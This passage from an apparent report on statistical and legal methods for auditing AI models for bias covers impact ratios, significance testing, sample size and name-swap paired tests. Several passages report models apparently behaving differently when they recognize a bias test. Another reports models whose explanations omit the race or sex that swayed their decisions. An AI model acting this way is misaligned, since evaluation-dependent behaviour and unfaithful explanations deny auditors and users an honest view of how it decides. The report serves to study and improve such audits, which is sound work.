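The two main alternatives to the impact ratio are the difference in rates and the odds ratio. The difference is one rate minus the other, in percentage points. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 95% chance of an answer means odds of 19 to 1, and a 98% chance means odds of 49 to 1. The odds ratio for these two rates is 19 divided by 49, or 0.39.

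This table applies each measure to the examples so far, with the less favoured group's rate first.

| Favourable outcome | Rates | Impact ratio | Ratio of unfavourable rates | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a benefit | 67% v. 90% | 0.74 | 3.3 | 23 | 0.23 |
| Getting a job, selective employer | 1.5% v. 2% | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Getting a job, unselective employer | 73% v. 90% | 0.81 | 2.7 | 17 | 0.30 |
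| Full answer from a chatbot | 95% v. 98% | 0.97 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.39 |
| Negative drug test in Boston | 98.7% v. 99.7% | 0.99 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.21 |

Which disparity is worst depends on the measure. The Boston drug test has the mildest impact ratio of the five but the most extreme odds ratio.

The impact ratio suits scarce benefits, such as jobs or places on a shortlist, which most people in every group do not receive. For rare harms, such as refusals or toxic replies, the ratio of unfavourable outcome rates is more informative, provided that the auditor also reports how rare the harm is.

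The difference in rates is best for estimating how many people a disparity affects. If the second group sends the chatbot a million requests, a 3-point difference means it gets 30,000 more refusals than it would get at the first group's rate. The difference stays the same size whether the auditor counts answers or refusals. However, it can make a rare harm look negligible. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold increase, but the difference is only 0.09 percentage points.

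Switching from answers to refusals inverts the odds ratio, from 0.39 to 2.6, but doesn't change how strong the disparity appears. That makes the odds ratio useful for comparing models or sets of prompts with very different refusal rates. Logistic regression, a common method for comparing groups while holding other factors constant, also produces odds ratios. But people easily misread them. The unselective employer hires Black applicants at 81% of the white rate, yet its odds ratio of 0.30 could be misread to mean that they are only 30% as likely to get a job.

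None of these measures accounts for how serious the harm is. The First Circuit observed that a small increase in a drug's mild side effects might be acceptable when the same increase in deaths would not be. Similarly, refusing to write a birthday poem matters less than refusing to explain a prescription. An auditor should therefore publish the counts for each group and type of request, so readers can calculate whichever measure suits the harm.

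### Scores, grades and rankings

Many hiring tools give each applicant a score and leave the decision to the employer. Barach notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent audit of automated hiring tools. The law has a separate formula for these scoring tools. The auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the largest share. The employer must publish the resulting impact ratios, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

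The median is a convenient cutoff because the auditor doesn't need to know each employer's actual cutoff, and a vendor can't pick one that makes its results look better. But few employers interview exactly half of their applicants, and the ratio can change a great deal with the cutoff. Suppose a model scores 100 applicants from each of two groups on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Employer interviews applicants who score | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
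|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 20% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 8 or more | 38% | 30% | 0.79 |
| 7 or more | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |
| 6 or more | 80% | 78% | 0.98 |

Half of the 200 applicants score 7 or more, so the New York formula gives 0.92. An employer that interviews only those who score 9 or more would have a ratio of 0.50 with the same model and applicants. Raghavan and Kim warn that employers can exploit this by choosing a cutoff that equalises the selection rates. If the people who make later decisions can see the scores, the group with lower scores may still lose out.

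The formula works even less well for grades, because the result depends on how the same scores are grouped. Suppose the model calls applicants who score 8 or more "strong", those who score 6 or 7 "fair" and the rest "weak". The median applicant is "fair", so only the "strong" applicants are above the median, and the ratio falls from 0.92 to 0.79. If the model instead sorts applicants only into "suitable" (6 or more) and "unsuitable", 158 of the 200 are suitable. The median applicant then has the top grade, so nobody can be above the median and the formula divides zero by zero.

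In a ranking, the formula compares how many people from each group reach the top half. This comparison is of little use if the employer only looks at the first ten names, because one group could fill all ten places even if the two groups split the top half equally. Some employers work down the list until someone accepts an offer, so they have no fixed cutoff to test. An auditor who knows how the employer uses the ranking can calculate the ratio at several realistic depths, such as the top 10, 20 and 40.

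Under the Uniform Guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass-or-fail test may not justify using the same test to rank people. But rankings can be harder to challenge. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor cited a case in which Black applicants scored lower on a test, but the test had no cutoff and was only one of many factors in hiring. The lower scores therefore didn't prove that the test had kept them out of jobs. An employer could make the same argument about a model's scores if a manager sees them alongside other information.

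### Text and pictures

Dividing one average text score by another and comparing the result with 0.80 provides no evidence for or against adverse impact, because the ratio depends on the scoring scale. In the résumé experiment, the summary for John Harris scored 0.81 for sentiment and the one for Diego Hernandez scored 0.68, a ratio of 0.84. If those scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, the same summaries would score 0.62 and 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ratio would fall below 0.80, to 0.58.

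An auditor can avoid this problem by counting something definite, such as the share of each group's summaries that mention the applicant's degree. The auditor can then apply the four-fifths rule to those shares, but a pass means only that the model mentioned degrees at similar rates across groups, and the auditor still won't know how the summaries affect interviews.

An impact ratio compares two groups' selection rates, which can't be calculated for generated pictures because there are no applicants. If a model draws 44 women and 56 men in 100 pictures of managers, dividing 44 by 56 gives 0.79, but this only compares the two groups' shares of the pictures.

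## Statistical significance when samples are unlimited

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap, but not whether chance could have produced it. Courts use tests of statistical significance for that. A gap is statistically significant if one at least that large would be unlikely when both groups have the same chance of being selected. Courts apply these tests to employers, who have a fixed number of applicants. But an auditor can query a model as often as the budget allows, and with enough queries almost any gap becomes significant.

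### Two or three standard deviations

The courts' usual standard comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. In the 1970 census, 79.1% of the county's residents were Mexican-American, but over 11 years only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service had Spanish surnames. Random selection would have produced about 688 on average.

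The standard deviation measures how far random draws typically fall from the expected number, and here it was √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12 people. The shortfall was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote in a footnote that, as a general rule for large samples, a social scientist would doubt that a drawing was random if the result differed from the expected number by more than "two or three standard deviations".

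*Castaneda* concerned intentional discrimination under the Constitution, but courts now also apply its rule in disparate impact cases. In the Boston drug-testing case, the First Circuit observed that the wording "two or three standard deviations" is imprecise, because every number greater than two or three is greater than two. It found that most federal courts have settled on 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of 5%. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups had the same chance of the outcome.

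*Castaneda* compared a list of people with a population, and the choice of population was central to another 1977 case, *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. To compare two groups' selection rates with each other, auditors can use the two-sample z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The numerator is the gap between the rates, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the gaps that chance alone would produce.

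The employer that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has a combined hiring rate of 25%, so the denominator of z is about 0.061 and z is about 1.63. The gap isn't significant because z is below 1.96, even though the impact ratio is only 0.67. If the employer had 1,000 applicants in each group and hired at the same rates, z would be about 3.2 times as large, because it grows with the square root of the sample size. At that value, about 5.2, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

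In the Boston case, the difference between Black and white officers' test results was 0.81 standard deviations in 2001, and it was clearly significant in only three of the eight years. When the plaintiffs combined all eight years, the difference was 7.14 standard deviations.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the four-fifths rule and a significance test to about 4 million real job applications scored by the software company pymetrics. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and z was at least 1.96. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.90. A rough calculation from the share of applicants who gave their race puts z at about 36, too high for chance to explain the gap, but the ratio still passed the four-fifths rule. Of the 772 individual positions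 with enough data, 136 failed both tests for Black applicants, though correcting for the number of tests reduces that count.

### Choosing the sample size

An auditor can settle a dispute by sending a model another 10,000 queries, whereas an employer can't produce more applicants. Suppose an auditor runs 100,000 independent queries for each of two groups, and the model recommends interviews for 51% of résumés from one group and 50% from the other. The impact ratio is 0.98, but z is about 4.5, well past the courts' threshold.

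With 10,000 queries per group and the same rates, z would be about 1.4. A company that wanted to report no significant difference and a critic who wanted to report one could both do so for the same model by choosing how many queries to run.

The z-test's null hypothesis is that the gap is exactly zero. A language model calculates each word from the whole prompt, so changing a name will nearly always change the probability of a recommendation at least slightly. The auditor can be fairly sure of this before running the test, so a significant result mostly confirms that the sample was large enough to detect the difference. Raghavan and Kim make a similar point about large hiring datasets, where a test can pick up small, idiosyncratic biases that may not warrant legal action.

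Checking the results before sampling ends is also risky. Even if a model treated both groups identically, an auditor who recalculated z after every batch and was willing to keep sampling indefinitely would eventually see it pass 1.96.

Significance is still a useful check against flukes, such as a gap of 10 points between two groups of 100. But it doesn't measure how large or important a gap is. Tobia (2017) warns in *Disparate Statistics* against reading a p-value of 5% as a 5% probability that the gap is due to chance, because the calculation assumes that chance is the only cause. Ruling out chance also doesn't identify the real cause. Justice Powell, dissenting in *Castaneda*, accepted that the shortfall of Mexican-American jurors was not random but thought it more likely to have neutral causes than discriminatory ones.

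### How large a gap matters

Practical significance is a judgement that a gap is large enough to matter, and courts disagree about whether plaintiffs must show it. Tobia cites a count in which six federal appeals courts favoured considering it at the first step of a claim, three opposed doing so and three had no clear precedent. The split may be narrower than this count suggests, because some courts use the phrase to mean the strength of the evidence, not the size of the gap. Still, the Fifth Circuit once dismissed a 4.5-percentage-point gap as trivial, while the First Circuit allowed the Boston case to continue with a 1-point gap.

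Tobia sides with the First Circuit. On this view, the law aims to remove every unnecessary barrier, however small, and the size of the gap should matter only when the employer tries to justify the practice. The First Circuit also worried that there was no objective measure of "large enough". It expected two safeguards to keep most trivial gaps out of court anyway. Proving that a small gap is significant takes a large sample, and large samples are "often unavailable". Plaintiffs must also overcome the employer's business necessity defence.

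Neither safeguard works in a typical model audit. Large samples are easy to generate, and most audits stop at the first step, so nobody has to justify the model's behaviour. Auditors therefore have to give practical significance more weight than the First Circuit did.

A small gap can still be harmful. For every million applicants from the less favoured group, a 1-point gap means about 10,000 fewer recommendations. The First Circuit asked why an employer should keep a practice that serves no business need just because it harms few people. The same question applies to a model that prefers some names to others, because that doesn't help the employer, however small the preference is. An auditor should report the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of people it could affect, so that readers can judge whether the gap is worth fixing.

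### Repeated queries are not independent

The calculation with 100,000 queries treated each one as a separate piece of evidence. That would be reasonable if every query used a different résumé, but auditors often write a limited number of résumés and run each one many times. If a model recommends a strong résumé on the first run, it will probably do so on most of the next 99, so the repeated runs provide very little evidence about how the model treats other résumés. The Boston police department raised a similar objection, that many of the same officers were tested year after year, but the First Circuit left it undecided because the department had not developed the argument.

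Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per résumé and ρ (rho) measures how similar the answers to the same résumé are. ρ is 0 if those answers are no more alike than answers to different résumés, and 1 if every run of a résumé gives the same answer. Dividing the number of queries by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations the queries are worth (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026).

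Suppose an auditor has 100 résumés and ρ is 0.5.

| Runs per résumé | Total queries | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50.5 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 500.5 | 199.8 |

If an auditor runs the same 200 résumés repeatedly, the effective sample size can never exceed 200. Running 1,000 different résumés once each would give an effective sample size of 1,000.

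Using the effective sample size can change whether a difference is statistically significant. If an auditor uses a separate set of 100 résumés for each group, runs each résumé 100 times, and gets recommendation rates of 52% and 50%, the ordinary formula gives a z of about 2.8. With an effective sample size of 198 per group, z is 0.4.

The value of ρ depends on the task, so the auditor has to estimate it from the data. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared the ordinary standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average score, with one that allowed for related questions. The corrected error was about three times as large on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

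*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological bias, collected answers to 116 survey questions for up to 2,700 biographical profiles. After the researchers corrected for the repeated use of each profile and question, the large effects of ideology remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same résumés by using each one for both groups, calculating the gap for each résumé, and basing the standard error on those gaps. This removes the variation that comes from some résumés being stronger than others. The effective sample size in the table no longer applies, because the standard error now depends on how much the gap varies from résumé to résumé, but the evidence still comes from only 100 résumés.

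Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it nearly always gives its most likely answer, avoids repeated runs but can exaggerate a small disparity. If a model recommends a résumé 51% of the time under one name and 49% under another, at zero it would always recommend the first and never the second. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. If the output is a single word, such as "yes" or "no", and the system provides the probability of each answer, the auditor can compare those probabilities directly.

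### What the result applies to

More queries reduce only the uncertainty caused by randomness between runs of the same prompt. An audit's result may also depend on the résumés, the wording of the instructions, the names and the model version.

| Source of variation | How an auditor can measure it | What the result covers otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness between runs | Run each prompt several times | One set of answers |
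| Résumés or cases | Use many different ones | The résumés tested |
| Instructions | Try several wordings | One wording |
| Names | Use several names per group | The names tested |
| Model versions | Repeat the audit on each version | One version |

A million queries that compare only "John Harris" with "Diego Hernandez" could measure very precisely how a model treats those two names, but they would be weak evidence of how it treats white and Hispanic applicants in general.

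NIST, the US standards agency, makes a related distinction in its *New Report* (2026) between an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, so two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. In a fairness audit, an employer that always uses the same instructions can treat their wording as fixed, but it needs a result that holds for new résumés. A regulator judging the same model for all employers would also need to know whether the gap between groups persists when the instructions change.

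NIST recommends statistical models that estimate how much results vary between questions and how much they vary between answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their performance varied more between table questions than between fallacy questions, although they answered each table question more consistently. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from adding table questions than from rerunning the old ones. An auditor could use the same method to decide whether to add résumés, names or runs.

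Claims about AI models in general are harder to support because the models become the sample. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that significance tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12% when applied to panels of 11 to 20 models. Running more queries on the same models doesn't correct this error rate.

### Deciding in advance

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a gap is small, because the sample may have been too small to detect a large one. To show that it is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin, and checks whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. A common method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval lies within the margin in both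 directions, the auditor can conclude, at the usual 5% error rate, that the gap is smaller than the margin.

With a margin of 3 percentage points, the earlier examples give these results, assuming independent observations.

| Selection rates | Observations per group | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant? | Provably under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% v. 20% | 100 | 0 to 20 | No | No |
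| 30% v. 20% | 1,000 | 6.8 to 13.2 | Yes | No |
| 51% v. 50% | 100 | −10.6 to 12.6 | No | No |
| 51% v. 50% | 100,000 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | Yes |

With 100,000 observations per group, the 1-point gap is both statistically significant and provably small, but 100 per group are too few to establish either. Although the impact ratio is 0.98 in both cases, the smaller sample is also compatible with a ratio as low as 0.78, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

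The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they could easily choose one just wide enough for the model to pass. They could use gaps found in earlier research, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) did for hiring, lending and medical decisions.

The smallest important gap also determines how many résumés the auditor needs. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which works equally well for comparing two groups' names on the same résumés:

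n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of résumés and δ is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. The term ω² is the variance of the true gap across résumés, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances between runs for each group, and K is the number of runs per résumé and name. The figure 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ.

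In one of Miller's examples, ω² is 1/9 and answers do not vary between runs. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 969 questions, and detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many. In another example, the test has 198 questions and answers vary between runs. Increasing the runs per question from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6 points, so an auditor looking for a 5-point gap would need more questions.

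The auditor can estimate the variances from a small pilot, then publish the margin, the number of résumés and the number of runs before starting the main audit. An audit that tests many groups or tasks will need a larger sample, because corrections for multiple tests make each gap harder to detect.

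## Tests that change only a name

Auditors of generative models rarely have real applicants to compare, so many of them use a paired test. They compare a model's outputs for inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name. Social scientists have tested employers and landlords this way for at least fifty years, in what they call correspondence experiments.

In the best-known example, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

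For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, though the gap varied a lot between companies. Men and women received replies at about the same rate overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

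A paired test of a language model has four steps:

1. The auditor collects or writes résumés and removes details that reveal the applicant's race or sex.
2. The auditor copies each résumé and gives each copy a name that people associate with a particular group.
3. The model receives every copy with the same instructions, either one at a time or side by side.
4. The auditor compares the outputs for copies of the same résumé.

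Changing only a name also works for advisory text, because an auditor can compare any feature of two summaries. Zollo and colleagues ran such a paired test on résumé summaries. The method doesn't work when the prompt asks for a picture of "a manager", because there is no name to change, but an auditor can still vary the user's name or the group that the prompt asks for.

### From a name to discrimination

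The argument behind a paired test is that the inputs differ only in the name, so the name caused any gap in the outputs, and therefore the model discriminates.

The inputs in each pair are identical apart from the name, but the applications can differ between groups of names when an auditor analyses only part of the data. Vohra and Ravikiran reran some of their hiring test with reworded instructions, and Black names seemed to do much worse than before. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on applications that had scored lower under the original wording (2.96 on average, compared with 3.39). When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the apparent effect of the new wording shrank from 0.32 to 0.01.

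If the inputs differ only in the name, a gap in the outputs is strong evidence that the name caused it. The auditor still has to rule out random variation between runs and, if the model is given several candidates at once, the effect of their order.

It is easier to show that the name caused the gap than to show that the model discriminates, because a name can signal more than race or sex. Discrimination can also mean either disparate treatment or disparate impact in law.

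A paired test is closer to evidence of disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the way to tell whether an employer acted because of someone's sex is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A paired test does almost exactly this. But it doesn't prove disparate treatment, because the Court also requires intent. An employer may not know that its model reacts to names, and it is unclear whether the model's behaviour could count as intent. An employer that sees the result of a paired test and keeps using the model might find it harder to deny intent.

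Disparate impact concerns rules that treat identical applicants the same but still harm one group more. Duke Power would probably have passed a paired test in 1965, since it applied its diploma and test requirements equally to Black and white workers. The requirements caused harm because Black workers were less likely to have a diploma or pass the tests, and a paired test removes such differences by giving both groups the same qualifications.

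A language model could behave in the same way. Suppose a model ignores names but marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, recommending 10% of them for interviews and 50% of all other applicants. An employer has 1,000 Black applicants, 300 of whom went to these colleges, and 1,000 white applicants, none of whom did. The model recommends 380 Black applicants and 500 white applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.76 and the model fails the four-fifths rule. But changing the name on any résumé would not change the model's recommendation, so the model passes the paired test even though the employer would have to justify the college penalty in a disparate impact case.

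### What applicant statistics cannot show

The main argument for paired tests is that, unlike statistics about real applicants, they isolate a cause. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants got the top score more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often scored at least 4. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications, but a paired test can separate these explanations.

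The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. A model that marks down Black names could still have an impact ratio of 1 if the Black applicants in a particular pool are better qualified. An employer therefore needs both a paired test, to find out whether the model reacts to names, and applicant statistics, to find out which groups get fewer interviews.

Removing names does not solve the problem either. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the real applications, GPT-3.5's impact ratios changed little. According to the supplement to a later version of their study, a simple statistical model could predict race and sex about as well from the redacted applications as from the originals. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of medical advice, cites similar evidence from nine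 other models, as well as a study in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

An auditor could change the college along with the name, but would then have to decide what the "one thing" in the Supreme Court's test is. Changing the college makes the test more complete if the college is a signal of race, but makes the two résumés unequal if it is a qualification. For their paired test, Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. This kept differences between colleges from skewing the comparison, but the test could not have detected a penalty for historically Black colleges.

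Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of colleges directly. They took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university of broadly similar standing in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges, the opposite of the example above. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, but the gap shrank when they edited the models' internal representation of race, which suggests race was at least part of the cause.

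### The direction of bias has changed

For their paired test, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teaching application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral summarized each version and rated it from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women above men and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers told the model to follow EEOC guidelines and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

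The later version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), reached the same conclusion. Hiring rates differed by a few percentage points. The researchers suspected that the gaps came from the final stages of training, when developers try to correct a model's biases.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used 6,006 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time, and it returned "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

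Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of pairs that favoured each group. With b = 953 and c = 443, the result is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

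Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). A preference for Black or female candidates could also be disparate treatment, since Title VII protects individuals of any race or sex.

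The study is good evidence that recent models don't share GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference for white names in this test. It is weaker evidence about 2023 models in general, because it includes only one. Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 rated minority candidates higher, though they used different jobs, a different question and apparently a later version of the model.

The average gap also understates how often the answer changed with the name. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its 3.01-point gap implies that about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white name. Some of these differences may reflect random variation or quirks of particular names instead of race. Still, a model with an average gap of zero could raise concerns about disparate treatment, because the Supreme Court held in *Bostock* that an employer can't excuse discrimination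 against an individual by treating groups equally overall.

### Rating and ranking

How an auditor asks the question may also affect the direction of bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates but gave women lower salaries when considering candidates one at a time.

Lukk tested 14 models on 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education costs. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When they ranked several requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below white claimants. They also placed Hispanic claimants slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance. There was no clear gap for Black claimants.

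The reversal is therefore clear only for Asian claimants, and it is small. A difference of 0.067 positions amounts to moving an Asian claimant down one place in about one in 15 rankings.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles per field from Morla and colleagues' test of AI agents and paired each profile with 40 names. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests in total.

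None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 rating points higher than white names, about half the advantage Lukk found. The rates of positive hiring decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points.

When the researchers added artificial disparities to the triage rankings, their method measured the large ones accurately but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. An equivalence test on extra data ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the 0.067 positions in Lukk's study, but the lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule out one that size.

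When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models, both effects went in the same direction as in Lukk's results, though either effect could have been due to chance. The reversal may therefore depend on something about those requests. It may also depend on whether the model can declare a tie, since Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and many earlier audits did not.

### What else a name signals

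A model might react to a name because of the social class it suggests, or because the name is rare. Morla and colleagues showed four models 30 names with no other information. The models identified the intended race every time, but the two commercial ones also rated the Black names as the least familiar. A lower score for those names could be a reaction to race, unfamiliarity or both. To isolate race, an auditor would need names that suggest different races but the same social status.

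*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns against the related mistake of assuming that a model that associates a surname with an elite university would also favour the person in a decision. The association shows only that the model links the name with status.

An employer may still be liable if its model is biased by class rather than race. A model that marks down names suggesting poverty, whatever the applicant's race, applies a neutral rule that may disadvantage Black applicants more than others. That could be disparate impact, even though the auditor found the bias with a test better suited to disparate treatment.

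### When the model recognizes the test

Two identical résumés with different names look like a test of bias, and a model may behave differently if it detects such a test. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the claimants' requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time.

In a disguised version, the claimants also had different circumstances, so no prompt contained identical requests. Each group appeared equally often with each situation across the whole set, so Lukk could still measure the average effect of race. The typical model now divided the money equally in only 2% of cases, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

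Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, so random variation raises the average once models stop dividing the money equally.

Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized the test, or that the prompts resembled bias tests in their training data. Equal shares could also be the right answer when the requests are the same. Lukk supports the first two explanations by noting that models rarely gave equal shares when the requests differed in the cause of the hardship, such as a layoff or a drinking problem. But many people would consider the cause relevant to who deserves help.

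Vohra and Ravikiran used a better comparison. They gave models sets of four applications that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and the models ranked all four equally every time. The models did the same when only the racial signal in the name differed, so ties are not specific to race.

The models may still have recognized the test. When the researchers later showed them the same prompts and asked what the prompts were for, the models labeled even the hobby version a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, but did so for only 2% of the disguised prompts.

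The wording of this question also affected the models' answers. When they chose from a list of possible purposes, they classified 70% of the disguised prompts as fairness tests, but also 74% of similar prompts in which race did not vary. The list probably suggested the answer.

### Order and missing context

In a side-by-side test, an auditor can also mistake the effect of a name's position for the effect of the name itself. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions, about twice the largest effect of race or ethnicity on the same rankings, though the data are insufficient to conclude that the position effect was larger. If an auditor always put the white name first, the model would appear to favour white candidates.

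Auditors can keep the order of names from biasing their results by putting each name in each position equally often, but employers might not do the same. An employer that always lists applicants alphabetically could repeatedly give the same surnames an advantage.

Another problem is that test prompts often contain much less information than an employer's real instructions. Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate and then had them screen résumés with different names. With simple instructions, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a culture description from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points.

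The gaps disappeared when these three models explained their reasoning before deciding. When the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps returned for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers tested the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, and it also favoured Black candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, so reading a model's explanations is not a substitute for a paired test.

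Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models but kept their prompts minimal, so their results don't show whether realistic instructions still produce such gaps. An employer can find out by running the paired test with its own job description and instructions.

### Who writes the test prompts

Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, often works like a paired test. The tester writes a question such as "Why do you not like GROUP people?" and replaces GROUP with the names of different groups. Writing thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so testers often have a language model do it.

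Zollo and colleagues showed in their toxicity experiment that the choice of that model can make the worst of several chatbots look like the best. The researchers recommend combining several sets of questions and publishing the prompts and code so that others can repeat the test.

The same question can produce different results in a longer conversation. Zollo and colleagues asked chatbots hostile questions about gay people, immediately or after one, three or five ordinary exchanges about maths or health. Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the hostile question came first, but more biased when it came later.

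Users can also change a model's settings after an audit. Zollo and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of a white, an Asian, a Latina and a Black woman, and had a classifier score how sexualized each picture was. They repeated this at different values of one such setting, the guidance scale. At 3, the lowest value tested, the four groups had similar scores. At 7 and above, Latina women had much higher scores than the other groups, whose scores had barely changed. An auditor who tested the generator only at the lowest value would have missed the disparity.

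## Choosing the comparison group and the benchmark

To calculate an impact ratio, the auditor has to decide which group goes in the denominator and which people to count. In a lawsuit over a hiring exam, the people counted are usually those who took it. When a model generates pictures of nurses, there are no applicants, so the auditor has to pick a benchmark population whose make-up the output is supposed to match. The comparison group and the benchmark are separate choices, and either one can turn a pass into a failure.

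### The group in the denominator

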